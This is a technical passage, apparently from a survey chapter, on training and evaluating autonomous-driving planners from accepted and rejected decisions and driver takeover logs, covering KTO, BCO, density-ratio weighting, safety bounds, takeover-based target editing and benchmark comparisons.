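Jung and colleagues produced a similar failure in a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They took accepted answers from one kind of task and rejected answers from another, and varied the share of the data that came from prompts with both accepted and rejected answers. When that share was a quarter, training with KTO or an unweighted version of BCO made the model worse at the task that supplied the rejected answers.

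### The same push on a steering angle or a path

A planner with continuous actions always has unlogged actions close to the logged ones. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when training reuses the same accepts and rejects many times. For a single state, $p$ is the total weight on accepts and $q$ is the total weight on rejects. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width, the result depends on whether $p$ or $q$ is larger.

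If $q$ is larger, the mean of the bell curve has no stable resting place. To see this in scene B, describe each decision crudely by how far left it takes the car: 0 metres for stopping, 1 for edging past and 3 for swerving. The accepts average 0.48 metres and the rejects 1.09, and a policy cloned from the log has a mean $m$ of 0.9. If every label pulls or pushes in proportion to its distance, the total force on the mean is

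$$31\,(0.48-m)-69\,(1.09-m)\approx 38\,m-60.$$

At 0.9 metres the force is about −26, so the mean moves right. The force is −60 at 0 and −98 at one metre to the right of the lane. It gets stronger as the car moves towards the side of the road where the log contains no decisions.

If $p$ is larger, the mean does settle, but it can settle outside the range of logged speeds. Suppose waiting, creeping and going in scene A correspond to speeds of 0, 1 and 5 metres per second. The 73 accepts outweigh the 27 rejects, and the accepted speeds average 0.6 metres per second. But the rejects of "go" push the mean past "wait" to −0.9 metres per second, which means reversing out of the junction.

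KTO's curve slows this drift because labels far below the reference point lose their effect. It doesn't reverse the drift in scene B, because accepts lose their effect along with rejects. The nearest logged decision to a car drifting right is stopping, which has 30 rejects and 20 accepts, so the remaining effect still pushes the policy away from the log. Huo and colleagues weaken only the rejects, and only once the policy has moved far from them. The accepts keep their full effect and eventually bring the mean back. The proof assumes a fixed log and fixed label weights, which fits offline training reasonably well.

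Comparing two actions in the same state avoids a net push on that state's logits, because each pair raises one action's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount. This holds however badly the system did in that state. If each action has its own logit, the logit for an action outside the pair, such as mounting the pavement, doesn't change.

Real networks share parameters between actions, which weakens this protection. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that DPO can widen the gap between a preferred and a dispreferred answer while making both less likely, with the lost probability often going to answers that were already common. Where it goes depends on the starting probabilities and on how similarly the network treats the answers, according to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025). For continuous actions, *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic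 Manipulation* (2026) reports that the gradient of a pairwise loss on log-probabilities can grow without limit as the policy's normal distribution over actions narrows. Comparing mean actions instead keeps the gradient bounded.

### Removing the push

**Weighting by density ratio.** Jung and colleagues recognise that their proof for BCO needs accepts and rejects from the same distribution of prompts. If a deployed chatbot writes well and codes badly, most accepts will concern writing and most rejects coding. They therefore multiply the loss on each reject by

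$$w(s)=\frac{p^+(s)}{p^-(s)},$$

which makes the rejects count as if they came from the same states as the accepts. To estimate $w$, they train a classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether its label is an accept, then divide the predicted probability of an accept by that of a reject.

That shortcut assumes equal numbers of accepts and rejects. Otherwise, the result must also be multiplied by $n_U/n_D$, the number of rejects divided by the number of accepts. The correction hardly matters in the invented log, where the weights are 2.50 in scene A and 0.41 in scene B. In a log with 950 accepts and 50 rejects, omitting it would make every reject's weight 19 times too large, unless the classifier was trained on a balanced sample.

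At the start of training, these weights set the acceptance threshold in each scene to that scene's average, which is 73% in scene A and 31% in scene B. Training now pushes stopping at the roadworks up, because its 40% is above scene B's threshold, and pushes swerving down. The pushes in each scene add to zero.

In a test against answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 1.6-billion-parameter model won 12.2% of the time with plain classification, 13.8% with the reward shift added, 14.8% with weighting instead, and 16.2% with both. Classifier quality also mattered, because replacing the ensemble of eight classifiers with a single one cut the 16.2% to 14.6%. These differences are small and come from one model, but full BCO also did better in the earlier test with mismatched tasks, where it stayed above the starting model while KTO fell below it.

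If the classifier receives every detail of the state from a driving log, it may learn to predict nearly every label, which would make the weights extreme. If the state already shows the car braking, the classifier may also mistake a bad decision for a hard situation. Giving it a coarse description of the road and traffic just before the decision is probably safer.

The weights also make rejects count least in the scenes where the system fails most. If reviewers rejected everything the car did in some scene, $w$ is zero and training ignores that scene. Jung and colleagues tried leaving the rejects unweighted and multiplying the accepts by $1/w$ instead. This sets the same threshold in each scene but keeps the full weight on rejects, so it seems better suited to safety. In their tests, it was the best variant against one model's answers but did worse than no weighting against another's.

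In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume, as other methods do implicitly, that accepts and rejects share one distribution of prompts and that the reference policy's answers are acceptable with the same probability $\alpha$ for every prompt. Under these assumptions, they prove that training converges on the distribution of accepted answers as the data grows, provided the model can represent that distribution.

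The method sets the ratio of new to reference probability equal to the ratio of accepted answers to all answers, which can't exceed $1/\alpha$. An earlier method used the ratio of rejected to accepted answers, which becomes infinite for an answer that people always reject. The bound makes training more stable, but it doesn't correct for differences between the logged scenes and those met in deployment.

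In the invented log, a constant $\alpha$ gives target probabilities that don't add up to 100% within each scene. Reviewers accepted 52% of decisions overall, and with $\alpha=0.52$ the target probability for each decision is its reference probability times $p/0.52$. In scene B the targets are 38% for stopping, 17% for edging past and 4% for swerving. These add up to only 60%, so the policy can put the remaining 40% on decisions nobody has taken. In scene A the targets add up to 140%, which no policy can reach. Using $\alpha=0.73$ in scene A and $\alpha=0.31$ in scene B makes the targets in each scene add up to 100%.

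Engineers can also count an accept as +1 and a reject as −1, then subtract a baseline, the state's average label, from each of its labels. In scene B the average is −0.38. After subtraction, the pushes become +0.090, −0.006 and −0.084, the same changes in logit as before, and the unlogged decision gets no push.

The baseline has to change the direction of the update. Giving each scene its own reference point in KTO doesn't do this, because $z_0$ affects only the size of a label's update. In BCO's logistic loss, a separate reward shift for each scene works because it changes the balance between accepts and rejects. Either way, if the log has only one label per state, a model has to estimate the average from similar states, and the result will be only as good as that model.

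**Staying close to the reference policy.** Huo and colleagues also find that when rejects outweigh accepts, a stable resting point exists only if the strength of the pull towards the reference policy, $\gamma$, is greater than $q-p$. In scene B, $q-p$ is $0.69-0.31=0.38$. At $\gamma=0.5$, the car in the lateral example settles 1.25 metres to the right, a stable but very bad position for driving. At $\gamma=1$, it settles 0.48 metres to the left, within the range of logged decisions.

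Density-ratio weights make $p$ and $q$ equal, and any positive $\gamma$ is then enough for stability. The pull is still needed, because with $\gamma = 0$ a Gaussian policy drifts even when $p = q$, unless accepted and rejected actions have the same mean.

The direction of the KL term also matters. Suppose training moves 40% of the probability to an action that the reference policy takes once in a thousand times. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is then about 2.1, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the version in PMPO, is about 0.5, so the first penalises unfamiliar actions much more. KTO uses the first only to set its reference point, so its loss does not directly penalise this shift.

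The most cautious remedy is to keep cloning the logged decision unless another logged decision is clearly better in similar states. In scene B, reviewers accepted stopping 30 percentage points more often than swerving, a gap of about three standard errors, so it is reasonable to replace "swerve" with "stop" as the training target. They accepted stopping only 10 points more often than edging past, a gap of less than one standard error, so "edge past" should remain the target where it was logged. This approach never assigns probability to driving onto the pavement, but it also can't learn a manoeuvre that isn't in the log.

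### What PreSa's safety bound covers

None of these remedies ensures that the new policy will meet only familiar states, because small changes in its decisions add up over a drive. If one decision in a thousand takes the car into an unfamiliar state, a planner that makes ten decisions a second has a 45% chance of reaching one within a minute.

Gong and colleagues offer a guarantee that appears to address this. They introduce it by noting that good performance on a static dataset doesn't ensure safety in the states that the learned policy reaches. They then define a safety score $F$, which is the average probability that the policy's own segment scores assign to the correct safety label. If $\hat F$ is that average on $N$ logged segments, then with probability at least $1-\tau$, every policy in the class satisfies

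$$|F-\hat F|\le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the class of policies could fit random labels. With the 20,000 segments in PreSa's main experiments and $\tau=0.05$, the last term is about 0.01. The paper does not report $\mathfrak{R}_N$ for its networks, so the total could be much larger.

The bigger difficulty is that $F$ and $\hat F$ are both averages over segments from the log's distribution. The formula uses the policy only to classify other drivers' segments, so the policy never chooses an action that affects the next state. The bound rules out memorising the labels, and a larger log makes it tighter. But it doesn't imply Gong and colleagues' conclusion that a policy that looks safe on the log will "with high confidence, remain safe when deployed".

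A policy can even keep its safety score while almost never taking the actions the logging policy takes. Suppose we divide any policy's probability of each of those actions by 100 and give the rest to actions the logging policy never takes. The new policy then takes unlogged actions at least 99% of the time. If segments have equal length and there is no discounting, every segment's score falls by the same amount, and so does the average score that PreSa subtracts as its reference point. The safety score therefore stays exactly the same on both old and fresh segments. PreSa's pairwise loss doesn't change either, because it uses only differences between scores. PreSa's bell-curve policies can't be changed in exactly this way, but the bound doesn't depend on the bell curve.

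The experiments suggest that the safety condition helps but doesn't guarantee safety. Raising the required score $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost on the drone-circling task from 2.21 to 0.72, where 1 is the limit. At 0.85, the cost was 1.13, still above the limit. With PreSa's standard settings, the cost was 1.87 and 1.27 on two tasks where a car presses buttons, and 1.96 on a swimming task.

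### How much coverage a guarantee needs

A guarantee about deployment has to compare the states and actions of the new policy with those in the log. In Ren and Xie (2026), *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, each run of $H$ decisions gets a single label, much like a labelled driving segment. Coverage enters the theory through a number $C$, the largest value over all steps, states and actions of

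$$\frac{d_{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d_\mu(s,a)}=\frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_\mu(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best available policy. The factors on the right separate familiar states from familiar actions. If the best policy meets roadworks three times as often as the log does and edges past four times as often once there, $C$ is at least 12. If it ever does something that the log never contains, $C$ is infinite. Importance-weighted tests use similar ratios. Whether accepts and rejects come from similar states doesn't affect $C$ at all, so a log can have excellent coverage and still cause the problem in scene B.

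Ren and Xie prove that after $n$ labelled runs, their algorithm's expected total reward falls short of the best policy's by roughly $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A run has $H$ decisions, each earning between 0 and 1, so its total reward can be as high as $H$. Keeping the shortfall at a fixed fraction of $H$ takes a number of runs proportional to $H^2C$, so doubling the length of a run quadruples the labels needed, and halving the coverage doubles them. They also prove that no algorithm can reduce the dependence on $H$, even with good coverage and fully predictable transitions. The extra runs are needed because each run has one label instead of $H$.

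The result assumes that a run's label equals, on average, the sum of what its decisions earned. A takeover breaks this assumption because one bad decision can cause it after 29 good ones. Ren and Xie show that such all-or-nothing labels can be far harder to learn from. In their worst case, each step has one right action out of two, and a run succeeds only if all its actions are right. If the logged actions were chosen at random, almost every run fails, and a failure gives almost no information about which step was wrong. Getting the expected shortfall below 1/8 can take $2^{H-2}$ runs, which is 256 for ten decisions and 268 million for thirty, even though $C$ is at most 2.

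Learning from a fleet log should be much easier than this worst case. If people accept 95% of thirty-decision segments, the average decision passes about 99.8% of the time, and each accept is evidence that all thirty decisions were fine. The exponential bound is more relevant to a new robot that fails most of its attempts. The bound is also a good reason to label shorter segments or pinpoint when the fault occurred.

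| Condition in the theory | Could a fleet log meet it? |
|---|---|
| Independent runs from one logging policy | Roughly, with one software release and only a few clips from each journey |
| Labels that average to a sum over decisions | Perhaps for ratings of comfort, but not for takeovers |
| Coverage of the best policy's states and actions | For routine driving, but seldom for rare hazards or manoeuvres the old software avoided |
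| A model able to represent the true rewards and values | Nobody can verify this, and it fails if people react to something the sensors miss |

The guarantee also applies only to a pessimistic algorithm, which judges each policy by a low estimate of its value that still fits the data. This discourages it from choosing actions for which the log has little data. KTO, BCO and PreSa have no such step, so the theorem wouldn't cover them even if a fleet met every condition in the table.

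When the log covers the best policy poorly, collecting better-chosen labels may help more than changing the loss. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied comparisons between runs and found that more comparisons are needed when the log covers that policy poorly. They learned a simulator from the log, ran promising policies in it, and asked for comparisons of the simulated runs. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, coming within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale took 225 comparisons with simulated runs and 642 with logged runs. A method that could act in the real environment needed 75.

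Reviewers could accept or reject simulated driving segments in the same way, but the simulator depends on the log, so it is least reliable in situations the log lacks. A log of flawless driving is not ideal either. Pace and colleagues generally needed fewer comparisons as the logging policy improved, but when the log came from the best policy alone, the runs were so alike that it was hard to learn what people wanted.

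## Driving planners trained on takeover logs

Ren and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a driving planner, from raw log to tested policy, using takeovers from the production cars described at the start. They derived every label from the moment a driver took the wheel, without anyone reviewing clips or comparing paths.

The planner proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, assigns each a confidence, and follows the start of the path with the highest confidence. The car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after every takeover. Filtering out segments with missing sensor data or broken tracks left 11,162 takeovers and about four million frames. Besides the navigation problems mentioned earlier, the main causes were lane changes (33.5%) and obstacles (22.3%). This filter doesn't remove needless takeovers, so the later steps have to handle them.

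### Moving the driver's correction earlier

Cloning these logs directly would teach the planner to react late. In the two seconds before the driver swerves around the sanitation worker, the recorded path still heads for the worker, and a planner that copies it will do the same.

Ren and colleagues therefore make copies of the correction that begin sooner. If $p(u)$ is the car's recorded position $u$ seconds from now, the copy shifted by $\Delta$ is

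$$\tau_\Delta(u)=p(u+\Delta)-p(\Delta),\qquad 0<u\le 6\text{ s}.$$

They take the recorded drive starting $\Delta$ seconds ahead and slide it back to where the car is now, with $\Delta$ set to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. In the example, a shift of 1.5 seconds makes the swerve begin after half a second instead of two.

Shifting a manoeuvre in time also moves it along the road, by 20 metres for a two-second shift at 10 metres per second. That helps when the car has to brake for a pedestrian, but in a right turn the same shift would make the car turn 20 metres before the corner. In two of the paper's four illustrated cases, some shifted paths leave the road. The method discards a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's current speed by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees. These limits are loose, since no car can lose 5 metres per second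 in an instant, so a scorer has to judge the remaining paths.

The planner supplies most of the other candidates. Each of its 32 paths appears once unchanged and three times stretched or squeezed at random. With the five shifted corrections and the recorded path, that makes 134 candidates per frame. The planner's own paths matter most when the takeover was unnecessary, because one of them may already have been fine.

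### A loss that uses only rejects

The scorer is a neural network that takes the planner's internal description of the scene as input and scores each candidate path. It is trained with two losses. The first, trajectory matching, treats the candidate closest to the recorded path as the correct class in a classification problem. This is much like behavior cloning, and it means that ordinary driving and driving after a takeover serve as accepts. In the six seconds before a takeover, this loss has a tenth of its usual weight.

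The second loss applies only to those six seconds and treats the recorded path as a reject:

$$L_{\mathrm{UP}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejects}}\,\log\!\left(1+e^{\,s^*-\tilde s}\right),\qquad \tilde s=\log\!\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{s_i}\right).$$

Here $s^*$ is the score of the recorded path, $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the scores of the alternatives, and $\tilde s$ is an average of those alternative scores that leans towards the highest. For alternatives that score 2, 0 and −2, the plain average is 0 and $\tilde s$ is 1.04. The loss falls as $s^*$ drops below $\tilde s$.

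Ren and colleagues credit the idea to the robot-arm method of Xia and colleagues, which builds on KTO. Ren and colleagues' loss keeps little of KTO. It learns only from rejects, while KTO also uses accepts. It also needs neither action probabilities nor a reference policy, because the scorer works directly on the coordinates of a path.

The reference point differs too. KTO averages over a microbatch of unrelated scenes, while $\tilde s$ comes from other paths in the same scene. Adding the same number to every score in a scene leaves the loss unchanged, so the difficulty of the scene cancels, as it does in a pairwise loss. But no person has judged the alternatives, and the loss treats the recorded path only as worse than their average, not as worse than any particular one of them.

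Training uses the logistic curve from the reject half of BCO rather than KTO's curve, so the scorer keeps learning from mistakes that it still rates highly. It also keeps learning from decisions wrongly labeled as rejects, such as those before needless takeovers.

Training can also reduce this loss by raising the scores of the alternative paths. The total upward push on those scores equals the downward push on the recorded path's score, and most of it goes to the alternatives that already score highest. A reject gives no evidence that those alternatives are good, so the scorer has to learn which paths are good from trajectory matching in other frames.

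Before a takeover, the two losses conflict. Trajectory matching raises the score of the candidate nearest to the recorded path, while the reject loss lowers the score of the rejected path, and the scorer will probably rate two nearly identical paths much the same. If all scores start equal, the reject loss has a gradient of 0.5 and trajectory matching has one of about 0.1, so the reject loss has the larger effect.

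### From scores to a new planner

Ren and colleagues use the scorer only offline, to edit the planner's training targets. In the six seconds before a takeover, they replace the recorded path with the highest-scoring candidate if that candidate's score is more than 0.1 higher. Everywhere else, the recorded path remains the target. In a sample of training batches, this rule replaced about 34% of the targets in those six-second windows.

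The planner then learns from the edited targets by a form of cloning. In each frame, training moves the planner's closest path, out of 32, towards the target and teaches the planner to assign its confidence to that path. Training changes only the parts of the network that produce the paths and confidences. The updated planner runs as the old one did, with no extra computation in the car.

This arrangement limits the effect of a bad label. If a driver took over for no reason, the reject may lower the score of a good path. The replacement is then likely to be one of the planner's own paths or a variant of one, so the planner learns something close to what it would have done anyway.

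### Results in reconstructed scenes

The first test used 15,202 frames of expert driving without takeovers, in which the scorer ranked candidate paths. Over six seconds, the path it chose was on average 1.56 metres from the human's, compared with 1.75 metres for a scorer trained only by trajectory matching and 5.00 metres for random choice. So learning from rejects didn't make the scorer worse at ranking paths in ordinary driving, but this test doesn't measure whether it detects the bad paths before a takeover.

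To test the planner, Ren and colleagues rebuilt 596 scenes from takeover logs held out of training. They used 4D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as a moving cloud of soft coloured blobs and can render what the cameras would have seen from a new position. As the planner drives, the simulator updates the planner's view. They excluded runs with hardware faults, which left 587 scenes for the main comparison. A run succeeds if it passes automatic checks, including checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs.

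The table gives success rates in per cent, with the number of scenes in each column heading, worked out from the published percentages.

| Planner | Cut-in (245) | Oncoming traffic (57) | Passing an obstacle (49) | Junction (189) | Unprotected left turn (47) | All (587) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed planner | 86.94 | 61.40 | 40.82 | 67.72 | 42.55 | 70.87 |
| Direct imitation of the log | 84.90 | 78.95 | 38.78 | 74.07 | 63.83 | 75.30 |
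| Targets from trajectory optimisation | 81.63 | 84.21 | 40.82 | 70.90 | 42.55 | 71.89 |
| Targets chosen by fixed rules | 86.12 | 75.44 | 48.98 | 71.43 | 59.57 | 75.13 |
| Direct optimisation against the scorer | 88.16 | 73.68 | 36.73 | 76.72 | 70.21 | 77.34 |
| Full method | 92.65 | 82.46 | 51.02 | 77.25 | 72.34 | 81.60 |

The deployed planner failed in 171 scenes, direct imitation, which keeps the late corrections, in 145, and the full method in 108. Half of the difference between imitation and the full method comes from cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane ahead. Imitation made the planner slightly worse in these scenes, as we'd expect if drivers tend to react late to a car cutting in. In one pedestrian scene, the deployed planner braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the new one started braking earlier, at about 3.8 metres per second squared,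 and stopped in time.

Direct optimisation uses the same scorer but trains the planner to produce the paths that score highest. It performed worse, probably because the planner's paths drift away from those the scorer was trained on.

In simulation, the deployed planner passed 71% of the scenes in which a driver had taken over. Some of those takeovers may have been unnecessary, and the simulation may not have reproduced every fault. The checks the paper names also don't include whether the planner followed the route, although missed turns and similar problems caused over a third of the takeovers. A planner could therefore pass a scene in which it annoyed its passengers by missing a turn.

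Other road users in these scenes repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. If the new planner brakes earlier, the car behind won't slow down in response, and a driver who would have given way won't do so. This could make a good planner look worse or an overcautious one look better. All the scenes also come from takeovers, so they can't be used to check whether ordinary driving has got worse. Ren and colleagues report no road trial of the updated planner.

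### Which parts of the method mattered

Ren and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed or changed. The full method appears twice here because the number of valid scenes varies slightly between experiments.

| Version | Valid scenes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 594 | 81.48% |
| Corrections shifted by up to 1.5 s only | 594 | 75.93% |
| Corrections shifted by 0.5 s only | 594 | 75.25% |
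| No random variants of the planner's paths | 594 | 73.23% |
| Five random variants per path instead of three | 594 | 78.62% |
| Full method | 591 | 81.39% |
| Unrestricted replacement of targets | 591 | 79.36% |
| Trajectory matching alone | 591 | 77.16% |
| Trajectory matching with paired labels | 591 | 76.31% |

Most of the benefit of shifting came from the two longest shifts, 2 and 2.5 seconds. This suggests that many corrections came at least two seconds too late, which fits the evidence from Zhou and colleagues that the fault usually occurs well before the takeover. The results for random variants are harder to explain. Going from none to three per path added about 8 points, but going from three to five took away almost 3. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the next section discusses.

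Unpaired labels beat paired labels by 5 points, and pairs did no better than trajectory matching alone. But the two versions differ in more than label format. The paired version treats the recorded path before a takeover as the preferred option, while the unpaired version treats the same path as a reject. The result is therefore good evidence that late corrections are bad examples for a planner to follow, but much weaker evidence that pairs are worse than single labels. A fairer test would pair the recorded path, as the less preferred option, with an earlier correction.

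Unrestricted replacement drops both the six-second window and the required lead of 0.1. This raised the share of targets replaced before takeovers from 34% to 78%, so in over 40% of those frames, the best alternative was ahead of the recorded path by no more than 0.1. With 133 alternatives, one will usually be slightly ahead by chance, and requiring a small lead seems to filter out many of these cases.

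### Simulated takeovers and rule-based labels

Real takeover logs are seldom public, so most researchers in this area generate their labels in a simulator. *TakeAD* uses pairs from takeovers by the rule-based driver described earlier. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TakeVLA, which uses the same kind of driver but trains a planner that describes its intended actions in words before it acts. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EMPlan, which applies a version of KTO to accept and reject labels that a program assigns by rule. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs from similar rules. None of these four methods learns from real drivers' reactions, and even in PreSa's small driving trial, people judged only simulated drives.

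These studies use two public benchmarks. In Bench2Drive, a planner drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, and other road users react to it. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. In NAVSIM, the planner receives recorded sensor data and produces one four-second path, which the simulator plays out among recorded traffic. NAVSIM's score is based on collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision.

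| Method | Source of labels | Form of training signal | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer with shifted corrections | Real drivers' takeovers | Rejects, plus trajectory matching | Reconstructed scenes passed | 70.87% | 81.60% |
| TakeAD | Rule-based driver's takeovers | Imitation, then pairs | Bench2Drive driving score | 61.82 | 71.39 |
| TakeVLA | Rule-based driver's takeovers | Words, imitation, then rewards | Bench2Drive driving score | 84.79 | 89.72 |
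| EMPlan | Rules in a simulator, closeness to human driving | Accepts and rejects, plus rewards | NAVSIM score | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| DriveDPO | Rules in a simulator, closeness to human driving | Pairs | NAVSIM score | 88.8 | 90.0 |

TakeAD first adds the expert's takeover actions to its original demonstrations and clones them all. It then trains on preference pairs with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference policy. Cloning alone raised the driving score from 61.82 to 63.64, training on pairs alone raised it to 63.44, and doing both raised it to 65.85. The share of routes completed on time without infractions rose more with pairs alone (from 25.35% to 33.18%) than with cloning alone (to 29.82%). This supports the idea that showing a planner what to avoid helps beyond showing it what to do.

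The rest of TakeAD's improvement came from repeating the process. Each round ran the latest planner in the simulator, collected several thousand new samples from takeovers, and trained the planner on them. The score kept rising until the fourth round. An engineer with a fixed log can do only the first round, but if the fleet keeps driving, takeovers logged under each software release could be used to train the next.

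Gao and colleagues, like Ren and colleagues, had no correct action to copy from the log for the last second before a takeover, when the planner is already making its mistake but the expert hasn't acted yet. They use text as the training target for that second instead. If the expert later took over to avoid a crash, they train the planner to output text such as "stop now to avoid a collision." Since this planner bases its actions on the text it generates, it should then brake sooner.

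In the first round of training, these earlier warnings increased the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. They had a smaller effect on the driving score, which rose from 86.73 to 87.25. The method requires knowing why the expert took over, which is easy when a rule triggers the takeover. With a real driver, the driver would have to give a reason or engineers would have to infer one.

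TakeVLA then uses reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes. The planner generates eight outputs per scene and gets a higher reward for staying near the expert's path and avoiding collisions. This raised the first-round driving score to 87.79 and the time to collision to 8.16 seconds. Two more rounds raised the driving score to 89.72 but hardly changed the time to collision. Gao and colleagues also varied the share of takeover data in the supervised stage. Performance was best at 20% and worst at 100%, presumably because the planner lost some of its ability to drive normally.

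### Labels from a scoring program

EMPlan's labels look most like accept and reject labels on logged decisions, but they are much easier to learn from. The planner produces many paths for each scene, and a program scores them. Chen and colleagues keep the quarter of the paths closest to the human driver's, accept those with a log-score above −0.6 and reject those below −1.0. The paths in between are safe but mediocre, and their average implied reward serves as the reference point $z_0$. An operating log has only one decision per moment, so it can't provide a separate reference point for each scene in this way.

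Fine-tuning with both KTO and direct training on the rewards raised the NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6, and KTO with the first-stage training signal reached 89.0. The paper has no result for KTO alone or for the rewards alone, so the reported gain doesn't show how much KTO contributed.

DriveDPO's experiments give better evidence about which rejects to use. Shang and colleagues sampled 1,024 paths from the planner in each scene and used the one that best combined safety with closeness to the human path as the preferred option. The score rose from 88.8 to 89.3 when the dispreferred option was the worst path, and to 90.0 when it was an unsafe path that closely resembled the human's. The planner learns little from a path that drives into a wall, because it would hardly ever choose one. Rejects from real takeovers avoid this problem because they record mistakes the planner was actually making.

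Both methods took their labels from the rules that NAVSIM uses for grading, so part of the improvement may come from learning the test's criteria for good driving. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that these rules can't cover every risk. Both papers also mention the need for a suitable simulator as a limitation. Engineers can make labels from a fleet log without a simulator, but they still need one to test the planner.

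### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The scores in the last column of the comparison table are not directly comparable. The success rate of 81.60% is the share of scenes without a failure, while the driving score of 71.39 is an average that gives partial credit for incomplete routes and applies penalties. The scenes also differ. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a driver had taken over, while NAVSIM contains many routine ones.

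A planner's NAVSIM score can be a poor guide to its Bench2Drive score. DriveDPO scored 90.0 on NAVSIM but only 62.02 on Bench2Drive, whereas *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 89.3 and 76.15 for another planner, VADv2. Across the eight planners for which the paper had both scores, the two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But SafeDrive, which had the best collision record of the eight on NAVSIM, ranked third overall on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to SafeDrive's caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving more heavily.

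NAVSIM scores have also clustered near the top. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that small differences there are now hard to tell from random variation. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, scored 94.7, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the data. They did this without retraining, by searching for paths that a planner's own scorer rates highly.

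Even two results on the same benchmark may not be comparable. TakeVLA's planner scored higher before any takeover training than TakeAD's did after it. EMPlan and DriveDPO use different sensors and image networks, so the 0.4-point difference between them doesn't show whether pairs are better than single labels. Bench2Drive scores also depend on how the rules handle slow driving. Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under one version of the rules and 73.86 under another.

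Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller can override the planner's steering and aim for the next point on the route instead. They switched this off and retested two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A program that used no camera input and drove towards each route point at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.57.

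## Testing a policy trained on these labels

The easiest tests to run on a new policy need only the log, and the ones that take the most work need people to judge the policy's own decisions. Engineers usually start with the log tests, because a policy that fails those isn't worth simulating.

### Held-out labels

Before training, engineers set aside part of the labelled log. After training, they check whether the policy gives higher implied rewards to the accepted decisions in that part than to the rejected ones. They should set aside whole drives, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and splitting the frames at random would put near copies of the training data in the test set.

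Accuracy is a poor measure when most labels are accepts. On a log with 950 accepts and 50 rejects, predicting "accept" every time is 95% accurate. A better measure is how often a random accept has a higher implied reward than a random reject, counting ties as half. In scene A of the invented log, a new policy that splits 70/25/5 between waiting, creeping and going has implied rewards of 0.34, −0.18 and −1.39, respectively. If the held-out labels follow the same pattern as the log, the policy ranks 81% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

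This result shows that the policy separates accepted from rejected logged decisions, but not that people would accept its own decisions. As with PreSa's safety score, shifting 90% of the probability to an unlogged action, such as reversing out of the junction, would lower each of the three implied rewards by 2.3, so the result would still be 81%.

Separate scorers have a similar weakness. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added 960 candidate paths to the best 64 from each of six planners. The best available path improved for every planner, but the path that a single learned scorer picked got worse by 1.5 to 1.9 points on NAVSIM's 100-point scale. Different measures can also rank scorers differently. In Ren and colleagues' test on ordinary driving, a scorer trained only on pairs picked the candidate nearest the human's path slightly more often than the final scorer did (12.65% of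 frames against 12.12%), but its average error was larger (1.73 metres against 1.56).

### Reweighting the log

The log can also give an estimate of how often people would accept the new policy's decisions. If $p(s,a)$ is the chance that a reviewer accepts action $a$ in state $s$, the new policy's acceptance rate in that state is

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,p(s,a)=\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,p(s,a).$$

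The right-hand side is an average over the logging policy's decisions, which are the ones with labels. So we can weight each label by how much more often the new policy would make that decision:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\mu(a_i|s_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an accept and 0 for a reject.

| Scene A | Logged | Accepted | Weight | Weighted accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
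| wait | 50 | 45 | 1.40 | 63 |
| creep | 30 | 24 | 0.83 | 20 |
| go | 20 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The weighted accepts add up to 84, so the estimated acceptance rate rises from 73% to 84%. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, and the effective sample size measures by how much:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{120.1}\approx 83.$$

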